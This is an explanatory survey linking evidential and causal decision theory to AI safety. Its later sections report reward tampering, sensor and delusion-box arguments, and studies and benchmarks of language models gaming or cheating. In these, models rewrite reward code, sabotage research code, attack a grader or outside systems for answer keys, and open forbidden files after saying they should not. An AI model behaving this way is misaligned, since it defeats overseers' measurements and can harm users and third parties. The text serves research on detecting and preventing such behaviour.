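The first bet is worth 1 on average, so Beauty accepts it. Suppose she then wakes in a white room. Three sequences remain possible: white then grey, white then black, and black then white. Each contains exactly one waking in a white room, so halfers and thirders both give each sequence a probability of one-third. A causalist values the second bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and declines it.

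An evidentialist in a white room reasons that she would make the same choice in a black room, because the two colours play the same role. She will therefore win twice if Tuesday's room is the opposite colour. She values accepting at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she accepts. But a policy of always accepting the second bet loses 3 on average. Being in a white room rules out the sequence black then grey, the only one in which accepting in a black room loses money, so her calculation includes accepting in a black room only in the cases where it wins.

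Conitzer suggests that, to a causal thirder, an evidential halfer usually makes two mistakes that cancel out. She counts an act's effects too many times, and she gives too little probability to worlds with many moments like the present one. Here the first mistake remains but the second disappears, because a white room and a black room are easy to tell apart. The bright and dim lights in Torture have the same effect.

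She could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence of what she would choose in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable. If we saw Kim being kind to someone on her left, we would expect her to be kind to people on her right too. The case also does not depend on memory loss, since two psychological twins with a shared bank account would lose in the same way.

### Where does the blame belong?

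Conitzer considers the Dutch book a serious blow to EDT. Wells also blames EDT, as do Isaacs and Levinstein, and the table of four agents partly supports them. If we replace EDT with CDT and change nothing else, the payments in the first four cases stop. Isaacs and Levinstein add that any sensible theory is best by its own standard, so a good objection has to make that standard look foolish. They think Torture does this without assuming that one-boxing is wrong. They cite functional decision theory in support, under which an agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different answer. This theory recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but doesn't recommend that John pay, because his decision procedure doesn't influence the coin.

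But the same test counts against CDT in Finkelstein's experiment, where replacing CDT with EDT removes the refusal. A causalist halfer also loses to Hitchcock's Dutch book. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfers against that Dutch book by arguing that CDT is the wrong theory for the Sleeping Beauty problem.

Blaming the rule for self-locating belief is most plausible in cases with many indistinguishable moments. An evidential halfer doesn't pay in the original version of Torture, and avoids the Dutch book against evidential thirders. But the rule can't explain Viewcomb or Newcomb Coin Toss, where nobody is unsure where or when she is, and blaming it fails once the lights or rooms differ in an irrelevant way. Such details can also change a halfer's beliefs. If Beauty sees red paper on one day and blue paper on the other, in an order set by a second coin, the usual halfer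 rule gives heads a probability of one-third once she sees either colour.

DiGiovanni objects that what people believe about the world shouldn't depend on which decision theory they accept, or on whether they care about their copies. Otherwise, someone unsure whether to accept EDT or CDT would have to let that uncertainty affect how much she learns from her evidence. Updating less can also go wrong when copies don't choose alike. Suppose ten people close their eyes and someone tosses a coin. If it lands heads, one of them, picked at random, gets a red jacket. If it lands tails, all ten do. Everyone in a red jacket may take a bet that wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Someone who stays 50% confident in heads after seeing her jacket, and counts only her own bet, values it at $2. But before the toss, a policy of accepting is worth 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = −$0.25 to each person.

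Those who blame step-by-step choice can explain the most cases, because only planning removes every payment and refusal in the table of four agents. Planning also avoids Conitzer's Dutch book, since the best plan is to accept the first bet and decline the second. But a planner must sometimes act against what she now knows to be best, as in counterfactual mugging. Someone who first hears of the problem after seeing the evidence may also ask why she should care about a plan she never made.

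DiGiovanni uses this last point to argue that nothing is wrong. If Beauty could commit herself on Sunday, EDT would tell her not to accept both bets. If she can't, she has already taken the first bet by the time she wakes, and the second is worth taking given her beliefs then. She therefore never chooses a certain loss when a better option is available. DiGiovanni likewise accepts paying in XOR Blackmail, because once a perfect predictor's message has arrived, nobody who refuses to pay can escape the disaster. Ahmed's defence of EDT in Torture is similar. Schwarz, in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, also denies that losing to a Dutch book shows Beauty is irrational, at least if she is a halfer.

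This defence is consistent, but Conitzer's Beauty can know the bookie's entire strategy and still lose. The bookie needs no information that she lacks, because he could sleep and lose his memory on the same schedule. An evidentialist who can modify herself also has reason to stop updating from now on. A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay thought it strange that updating could be correct if almost every agent would eventually give it up. DiGiovanni replied that those agents would stop updating because their earlier selves had bound them to, whereas nobody had bound him.

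## Why would a learning agent tamper with its own sensors?

In Torture, John rigs the warning light although he cares only about what his captors will do to him. An artificial agent may have a more direct reason to interfere with a signal, because its goal may be defined in terms of the signal. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program learns which actions bring it the most reward, a number that a device or a person sends it. The designers want the reward to reflect how well the program does its task, but a program that maximizes reward gains just as much from a high number unrelated to the task.

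Such a program has an observation-based utility, meaning a goal that depends on what its sensors or reward channel report instead of on the state of the world. Let *o* stand for a possible report and *s* for a possible state of the world. An act *a* is then worth

Σₒ P(o | a) r(o)

to an agent that values reports, and

Σₛ P(s | a) u(s)

to an agent that values the world.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 if its camera shows a clean room at the end of the day. If it spends the day cleaning, the room has an 80% chance of being clean. If it instead tapes a photograph of a clean room over the lens, the room has a 10% chance of being clean, because someone else might clean it.

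| | Camera shows a clean room | Room is clean |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 80% | 80% |
| Tape the photograph | 100% | 10% |

A robot tapes the photograph if it values the camera's report, but cleans if it values a clean room. Even if the tape might fail and expose the real room, the first robot would choose the photograph as long as the tape had more than a 78% chance of holding. If cleaning worked only half the time, that threshold would fall to 44%. The harder the task, the less reliable tampering has to be for the robot to prefer it.

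The robot may know that the room is dirty and have no false beliefs, unlike a person who takes a pill that makes her certain she is well.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would behave like this robot. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. The agent can program the box to replace incoming observations with any others. Their agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and favours simpler ones.

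| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward | Gives itself the highest reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observing success, the sooner the better | Shows itself success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its observations | Shows itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | How much its observations rule out | Does not use it consistently |

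Let *p* be the reinforcement learner's probability that the box exists, and let *r* be the average reward it could earn without using the box, where the highest possible reward is 1. Trying to use the box is worth at least *p*. Not using it is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), which assumes full reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box by the time *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), which is 67% if *r* is 0.5 and 83% if *r* is 0.8. The goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence, because each step of delay halves the value of success. If the box would show it success three steps sooner than real work could, it will use the box once *p* is above one-eighth.

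The knowledge-seeking agent has no motive to tamper with its sensors. It already knows what it has programmed the box to show, so the box would teach it nothing about the outside world, just as the driver who jams her own fuel gauge learns nothing from it about how much fuel she has.

For most of these results, Ring and Orseau give informal arguments instead of full proofs. They also consider what happens if the environment can rewrite the agent's code. Under certain conditions, the best reinforcement learner then acts exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because once the box supplies the highest reward, the learner can lose reward only if something changes its code.

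### Valuing a model of the world

Daniel Dewey also argued in 2011 that reinforcement learners would alter their environments to get reward without doing what their designers wanted. As one alternative, he discussed an agent that applies its own utility function to its whole history of actions and observations. Such a function can penalize tampering because the history includes actions such as taping a photograph over the lens.

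Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent should use its history to learn a model of the world, then calculate utility from the state of the model. He compared this to the way he cares about his dogs. When they are out of sight, he judges how they are from his beliefs about where they are and what they are doing.

In one of Hibbard's examples, three switches usually step through a cycle of seven patterns, but at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them lands the wrong way. The agent can see two of the switches, and gets 1 unit of utility whenever it correctly names the position of the third. It can also replace what it sees with anything it likes. If *p* is its probability that the third switch is on, its expected utility is *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. Plotted against *p*, this gives the same V-shaped graph that explains Good's theorem, so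 the agent has reason to keep looking. With an undisturbed view it can always name the third switch, because that switch copies the previous position of one it can see. After 70 steps of replacing what it sees, it would be right only about 72% of the time.

Hibbard supports the proposal with two examples, not a general proof. His first example also depends on the switches being unpredictable. If they never landed the wrong way, an agent that had learned the cycle would lose nothing by blinding itself.

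Another difficulty is that the designers must describe what they value before they know what the agent's model will contain. If they want John Smith to be healthy, the agent has to find something in its model that matches "John Smith" and "healthy", and it may find nothing or the wrong thing. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* concedes that the model must also be accurate, but replies that an inaccurate model would cause simpler disasters anyway, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

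### Changing the reward function or its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two problems that need different remedies. An agent may tamper with the reward function, the rule that turns information into reward, or it may leave the function unchanged and feed it false information.

They analyse both with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what can affect what. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event would cause it to observe more reward. This is possible only if a chain of arrows leads from one of the agent's decisions, through the event, to a reward, but the existence of such a chain doesn't guarantee that the agent has the goal.

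In the paper's main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, but the program that computes the agent's reward at first rewards rocks instead. The user will correct the program if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change it by standing on certain squares. An ordinary reinforcement learner changes the program to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

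One remedy is for the agent to judge all future outcomes by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing from a more generous one. Its behaviour then depends on how it predicts its later choices. If it expects to follow whatever reward function it has later, it avoids the user so that it will keep collecting rocks. This agent is choosing step by step, and it avoids correction for much the same reason that an evidentialist avoids looking in Viewcomb, which is to protect a later choice. If it instead plans as though it would always follow its current function, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it lets the user correct it and gathers diamonds.

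Another remedy is for the agent to treat the intended reward function as a fixed but unknown fact, and the user's feedback as evidence about it. This agent goes to the user as soon as possible, because the information will help it choose. But it might also seek information in bad ways, such as forcibly interrogating the user. And if its designers have misjudged how feedback relates to what users want, it may ignore a genuine correction.

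Neither remedy stops an agent from tampering with the inputs. In another version of the example, the agent sees only four squares at a time and can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. It gets the most reward by covering its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. The reward function still correctly assigns value to diamonds, but it can't distinguish these fakes from real ones.

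Here the designers could make the reward depend on the agent's whole history. In principle this works whenever some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, because they could reward only that way of acting. But if they knew that way of acting in enough detail to reward it, they could program it directly. Hibbard instead bases the reward on what the agent believes about the world. This requires a reward function that can interpret those beliefs correctly, and observations that sometimes reveal how the task is going.

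These remedies can be combined, but they rely on assumptions that may fail. One assumption is that the reward function affects the world only through what the agent does. If others can inspect the reward function, the agent may have reason to change it, for instance to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Even if the remedies prevent tampering, the designers still have to specify a good reward function.

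*Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) uses similar diagrams to work out when an observation can be useful. It defines an observation's value as the expected utility of the best policy that can use it, minus that of the best policy that can't. This matters for safety because if a correction carries no useful information, some optimal policy ignores it, and the agent may have no reason to obey it.

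### What does a reward tell an agent?

An agent that has to infer its goal from its rewards might tamper even if nobody has told it to value the reward signal. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that no observation can let such an agent rule out that its goal is the signal itself. If people send a large reward when they are satisfied with something in the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them.

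Suppose the cleaning robot is 90% confident that its reward depends on the room and 10% confident that it depends on what the camera shows. It can test this by holding up the photograph on a day when it has left the room dirty. The test has an expected reward of 0.1, which is 0.7 less than the 0.8 expected from a day's cleaning. But if the reward does depend on the camera, the robot can get 0.2 more on every later day. The expected benefit is 0.02 a day, so the test is worthwhile if the robot has more than 35 days left. Because the reward actually comes from the camera, the test will lead the robot to use the photograph from then on.

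The argument requires an agent that can think of the hypothesis about the signal, isn't strongly biased against it, can test it without losing much, and can take control of the signal. According to Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, the paper assumes that an advanced agent could probably beat a less capable one at any winnable game, so people could not count on stopping it. The same article notes that one of the assumptions fails for simple systems with restricted actions. In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

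Cohen, Hutter and Osborne discuss several possible solutions, and have concerns about each. One solution is to make the agent myopic, so that it counts only rewards in the near future. A robot that looked ahead only a week would not find the test with the photograph worthwhile. Other solutions include training agents to imitate people and making them risk-averse.

Critics question whether trained systems try to get reward at all, an objection Cohen discusses in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Training uses reward to adjust a system's behaviour, but the resulting system may pursue something else. Evolution favoured people who had many descendants, yet most people don't make this their overriding goal. If the analogy holds, the argument for tampering would apply only to agents that plan for reward, and whether trained models do so is a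 separate, empirical question.

### Learning that an agent can bias

An agent that learns its goal while acting on it may also influence what it learns. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) sets out conditions under which agents would do this. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The child gets a reward of 10 for being a banker if that is the goal, but only 1 for being a doctor if that is the goal.

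| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% |
| Each tosses a separate coin | 50% | 50% |
| The mother says "banker", the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% |

In the last row, the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask, and will ask the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. A process is unriggable if the agent's policy π makes no difference to the reward function it expects to end up with on average. If *H* is a complete history of actions and observations, and R_H is the average reward function the agent might adopt after *H*, then

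Σ_H P(H | π) R_H

is the same for every policy. This resembles the rule that a person's expected later probability equals her present one. But a person who conditionalizes obeys that rule automatically, whereas designers have to make sure that a learning process is unriggable. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* applies a related condition to people who are clarifying their own values. Someone's present valuation of an option should equal the average of the valuations she might reach after further thought.

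A riggable process can lead an agent to choose something worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose the child must give up 2 units to ask the mother but nothing to ask the father.

| | By a banker's standards | By a doctor's standards |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 8 | −1 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 2 in both columns. But the child will have a banker's standards after asking the mother and a doctor's after asking the father, so it compares 8 for asking the mother with 1 for asking the father, and asks the mother. An evidentialist in Viewcomb also compares figures from different columns when she pays not to look.

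An unriggable process may still be open to manipulation because, as in the Switch Problem, a fixed average doesn't prevent it. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule and get the reward if the other side wins instead. Either way, it is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent reverses the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

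Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. A process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines the right reward function, or at least its probability, and the agent can only learn about it. The child's process has this property when the parents agree, because asking either one reveals the same fact, but not when they toss separate coins. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", neither career is right until the child asks one of them.

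A designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by defining the reward function as the one the agent would have learned by following some fixed policy. For example, the child might decide that the right career is whichever one the father would recommend if asked. The mother's answer would then be useful only as evidence of what the father would say.

### When a helpful assistant hides information

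An agent that shares a person's goals may still interfere with what she sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies a human and an AI assistant who both gain when the human gets what she wants, although only she knows what that is. Each may also have evidence that the other lacks.

In one example, a woman asks for a list of the available versions of a software package. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software but can't tell her, and can only hide versions from the list. Suppose ten are available and two are compatible. If the assistant shows all ten, she has a 20% chance of picking one that works. If it hides the eight incompatible versions, she is certain to pick one that works. So the best assistant removes information from her screen, which seems to contradict the principle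 that free information never hurts.

Emmons and colleagues resolve this by distinguishing between actions and policies. An action interferes with the woman's observations if another action would give her a more informative signal and have the same effects on everything else. Hiding a version is interference in this sense, because a person who had the full list could delete entries from it herself. But the assistant's policy is to hide exactly the incompatible versions. If the woman knows this, she can use the short list, but not the full one, to tell which versions are compatible.

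They prove that there is always a best pair of policies in which the assistant's policy does not interfere. The idea is that if a policy does interfere, the assistant can replace it with a more informative one, and the human can add the missing noise to her observations herself. She then acts as she did before, so neither of them loses anything. For similar reasons, information can't hurt someone who chooses a whole plan in advance, or a well-coordinated team whose members share a payoff.

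The guarantee covers only the best pair of policies for the human and the assistant, and an actual human may not follow hers. Suppose an assistant needs to learn whether its user prefers computers with fast graphics chips, but she has to choose between two computers without them. The assistant might make one of them look as if it had such a chip, to see which she picks. She could instead use her choice as a code to tell the assistant her preference, but people don't usually choose computers that way. The assistant would have no need to mislead her if she could simply tell it what she prefers.

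An assistant may also interfere because people make mistakes. In another example, one of two settings for a command is useless and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary shows which setting is better, and a full manual also shows by how much. Emmons and colleagues assume that the user errs more often when the stakes are small. Under their formula, she averages about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because she makes more mistakes when the manual shows that the stakes are low. The assistant therefore shows her the summary, which is also interference at the level of the policy.

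### How far does the parallel with evidentialism go?

The child who asks the mother and the evidentialist who refuses to look in Viewcomb both change the probabilities they use from one option to the next. But asking the mother causes the child to become a banker, whereas refusing to look doesn't put a million dollars in the box. A causalist in the child's position would therefore ask the mother too.

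The same is true of the robot. Taping a photograph of a clean room over the lens causes the camera to show a clean room, whatever state the room is in, so a robot that values the camera's report will do this whether it is an evidentialist or a causalist. The table compares such a robot with John, assuming that both start out as evidentialists who decide step by step and that John counts every red-light moment equally.

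| Change | Robot that values the camera's report | John in Torture |
|---|---|---|
| None | Tapes the photograph | Pays to rig the light |
| Follow CDT instead | Tapes the photograph | Doesn't pay |
| Choose a whole plan in advance | Tapes the photograph | Doesn't pay |
| Value the world instead of the signal | Cleans the room | Pays, since he already values the world |

The robot tampers because of what it values, whereas John does so because of how he evaluates his acts. Choosing a plan in advance doesn't stop the robot from tampering, because the best plan by its own values is to cover the lens.

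An evidentialist robot that valued a clean room would have reason to cover the lens only if doing so were a sign that the room was clean. Getting a good report would not in itself be a reason. Suppose robots of its kind usually tape the photograph over the lens in houses that employ a cleaner, so that the room is 90% likely to be clean if the robot does this. The robot expects only an 80% chance of a clean room if it cleans, so by EDT it should cover the lens. A causalist robot would clean the room unless it was already confident that the house had a cleaner, because taping up the photograph does nothing to bring one in.

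## Do today's AI systems tamper with their evidence or reason evidentially?

Tampering is not a sign that an AI system is an evidentialist, since a causalist that wanted reward would tamper too. A system could also treat its own acts as evidence without tampering with its sensors. Researchers know much more about tampering than about evidential reasoning.

### Tampering with rewards and sensors

Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for any way of getting a high reward without doing the task as intended. This includes changing the reward code or its inputs, as the robot does when it tapes a photograph over its lens. It also includes copying a forbidden answer, which leaves the scoring system unchanged.

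In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an early experiment on reward code, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic rewarded a language model for simple kinds of gaming, such as flattery. The model later rewrote its own reward code without having been trained to, but in only 45 of 32,768 trials.

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study that used coding tasks from its real training runs. The researchers gave a model documents describing possible hacks, then trained it on tasks where those hacks worked. One hack was to end a program early with a code that signals success, so that the tests appeared to pass. Once the model had learned to hack, it also misbehaved in other ways, including sabotaging research code. Telling it during training that the hacks were acceptable prevented most of this other misbehaviour.

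In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 production environments that they knew were hackable. The model was then willing to tamper with its own reward function. In one simulated cybersecurity test it tried to take over the program that graded it, and in others it attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the same model never made an unauthorized attack.

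However, the trained model appeared well behaved in tests without a clear grader, and the researchers found no evidence that it sought reward beyond the current task. In this respect it resembled the myopic agents that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne discussed as a possible safeguard, but it would still do serious harm within a single task. Anthropic trained it to see what might happen if a developer made little effort to prevent reward hacking, so the experiment doesn't show how often released models tamper.

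The closest test of sensor tampering uses a much simpler world. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts a set of small grid puzzles from 2017 into text. In one puzzle, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can step onto a square that makes every tomato look watered. The observed reward depends on how many tomatoes look watered, and a hidden score depends on how many really are.

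| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

Three of the four models got reward for tomatoes that only looked watered. But the prompts didn't mention any goal or reward, so the models may not have understood what the square did. In another puzzle, one of them got a high safety score only because it mistook a square where it could be shut down for an item to collect. All four are also much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

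Some coding tests also give agents a chance to tamper with how their work is scored. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) lets agents edit the files that test their programs and checks whether they do. The tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) include chances to change functions used in the evaluation. But both tests also count other shortcuts, such as writing the expected answers into a program or skipping a verification step.

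### Cheating without tampering

The most recent comparisons of leading models are mainly about cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a public tracker that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The tracker's reward-hacking test runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Reward-hacking rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

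Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer as reward hacking, but also crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. For example, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent behaved badly, but it didn't falsify any measurement. We therefore can't infer from the overall rates how often these models would tamper with a scorer.

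*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) tested nine agents on ten kinds of task. Most tasks contain a clue that leads to material the agent shouldn't use. For instance, an agent might have to work out where a photograph was taken when a file elsewhere on the computer gives the coordinates. Noticing the clue doesn't count as cheating, but trying to read the file does. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest average cheating rate, at 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, at 77.9%.

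Three models appear in both sets of results.

| Model | Gray Swan's tracker | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

Claude Opus 5.5 cheats far less than Grok and Gemini in both, but Grok and Gemini rank in a different order in each. Cheating rates also vary widely between tasks. In CheatBench, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in five of the ten categories, but it cheated in 62% of its attempts at mathematical research. The rate also depends on the software that connects a model to its tools. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of cases with its developer's own software and in 97% with a general-purpose alternative.

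Agents sometimes cheat even when they recognize that they shouldn't. In one CheatBench task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, but opened the file in its next step. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, reports reward hacking in 57.1% of runs by seven agents. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they had recognized as invalid. These agents were unlike the students with their arms in cold water, who could take comfort from their results only if they didn't realize they had cheated.

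The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found lower rates in its cybersecurity tests. It counts an agent as cheating if the agent goes outside the scope of the test or does something the rules explicitly forbid. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates for five models, ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some attempts. Some agents probed the evaluation software to see if it would leak the answer. This is closer to tampering, but the agents were still trying to find the answer rather than fake a score.

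### Do trained models want reward?

The theoretical argument for tampering applies only to systems that pursue reward, and critics doubt that trained models do. A model could cheat out of habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, without thinking about reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for reward-seeking that changes what a model believes about its grader, the person or program that scores its work.

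The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and papers. One copy's documents implied that graders reward a certain style of code and that the model's developer prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same coding tasks. The first copy should use the style more often than the second if the model follows the grader, and less often if it follows the developer. The "grader gap" is the first copy's rate of using the style minus the second copy's.

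They tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at several points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The models often sided with the grader, and the gap tended to grow as training went on. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports a related test in which the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

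| Saved version | Breaks promise if grader rewards completing the task | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

These results suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model care about what its grader rewards. They don't apply directly to the o3 that OpenAI released, which also had safety training. They also don't show whether the model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

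The grader scores the answer after the model gives it, so answering as the grader wants causes the higher reward and involves no evidential reasoning.

### Learning from lucky records

Some AI systems do confuse good choices with good luck, because of how they learn. A sequence model learns to predict what comes next in a series. If it learns from records of people's choices and their results, someone can ask it which choice is likely in a record that ends well, and then have it make that choice. An AI system called Decision Transformer works in roughly this way. By Bayes's rule, the probability that it picks act *a* is

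P(a | success) = P(success | a) P(a) / P(success).

*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) illustrates the problem with a choice between two gambles and an option that always pays 1. Suppose the three options are equally common in the records, and each gamble has two equally likely payoffs.

| Option | Payoff | Average | Share of records that pay 1 | Share of records that pay 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
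| Small gamble | 1 or −6 | −2.5 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Large gamble | 5 or −15 | −5 | 0 | All |

If someone asks the model for a payoff of 5, it always takes the large gamble and loses 5 on average. If someone asks for 1, it takes the small gamble a third of the time, because a third of the people who got 1 got it by winning that gamble. It then averages about −0.17, although it could have got 1 every time by not gambling. More data wouldn't help, since the model already has the right frequencies.

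An evidentialist would take the safe option, because she considers how likely each payoff is given her choice. The model mistakenly uses the probability of each choice given the payoff, which neither EDT nor CDT recommends.

*You Can't Count on Luck* shows that models of this kind can reliably achieve only goals that don't depend on chance. One remedy is to replace the payoff in each record with the average payoff for that choice. Then only the safe option has the label 1, so a model asked for 1 will always choose it.

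### Mistaking an act for evidence

Averaging does not help when the people in the records had information that the model lacks. Suppose a model learns to run an ice-cream stand from the records of managers who read the weather forecast each morning. Half the days are sunny. The stand takes in 10 on a sunny day and nothing on a cloudy one. Putting up sunshades costs 1 and attracts no extra customers, but the managers put them up on 80% of sunny days and 20% of cloudy ones.

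| | Sunny | Cloudy | Average in the managers' records | Average if the model chooses without a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put up sunshades | 9 | −1 | 7 | 4 |
| Leave them down | 10 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

A model asked for a profit of at least 9 will put up the sunshades 80% of the time, because the managers put them up on 80% of the days with that much profit. If each record instead shows the average profit for its choice, a model asked for 7 will always put them up. Either way, the model pays for sunshades, which accompanied good luck but did not cause it.

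Here the model's error does resemble evidential reasoning. An evidentialist who took the managers' records at face value would compare 7 with 2 and put up the sunshades, like the woman who gave up smoking because smokers tend to have the gene for cancer. But an evidentialist who knew that she hadn't seen the forecast would realize that her own choice was not evidence about the weather. She would compare 4 with 5 and leave the sunshades down, as a causalist would.

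Pedro Ortega and colleagues call this kind of mistake a delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021), because the system "mistakes its own actions for evidence about the task". The mistake can also affect later choices. After putting up the sunshades for no good reason, the model will be 80% confident that the day is sunny, so it might order too much ice cream.

Their remedy is to treat each act as an intervention once the model has chosen it. The model may still learn from the act's effects, but not from the fact that it acted. Its probability of sunshine then stays at 50%, just as a causalist keeps P(K) where an evidentialist uses P(K | A). The remedy requires knowing what causes what. The model can learn to act this way if, during training, a teacher tells it what an expert would have done in the situations it has reached. The delusion also disappears if the model's input includes everything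 that influenced the people in the records, which here means the forecast.

Raymond Douglas and colleagues showed in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) that training a model on the results of its own actions also removes these delusions. Once the model has run the stand for a while without a forecast, its records will show an average of 4 with the sunshades and 5 without them. Today's language models begin as predictors of human text, but most then go through reinforcement learning on their own actions, which should make them less prone to this mistake. They may still reason evidentially about a predictor or copies of themselves, since their choices really may be evidence of what the predictor or the copies will do.

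### How do language models answer Newcomb's problem?

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues published *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*. Some questions have answers that all decision theorists accept, such as what EDT recommends in a particular case. Others are disputed, such as how many boxes to take. The researchers tested models from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, on both kinds.

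The models' attitudes differed a lot, though each model's attitudes were fairly consistent across types of question. Models that did better on the questions with agreed answers also tended to be more favourable to EDT. This doesn't show that greater ability leads to evidentialism, because companies train their models on different material, and the more able models' material may have included more arguments for one-boxing. A model might also recommend one box in a written answer but act differently when something depends on its choice. The models in the study are about two years old, so current ones may answer differently.

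No published test seems to have given a language model the chance to refuse free information for evidential reasons. A tester could start with Viewcomb, asking the model how many boxes it would take without looking, how many it would take after looking, and whether it would pay not to look. With a 90% reliable predictor, the answers should depend on how the model makes decisions.

| | Without looking | After looking | Pay not to look? |
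|---|---|---|---|
| Evidentialist, step by step | One | Both | Yes, up to $799,000 |
| Causalist, step by step | Both | Both | No |
| Evidentialist with a plan | One | One | No |

Ideally, the tester would ask each question in a separate conversation, so that the model couldn't make its answers agree. The tester could also make the predictor real by asking the model the same questions beforehand and filling the box according to its answers.

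If a model's answers were to take one box without looking, take both after looking, and not pay to avoid looking, they wouldn't match any row of the table. The model might have learned the evidentialist's answer to Newcomb's problem without learning to work out, as she does, what it would do next.
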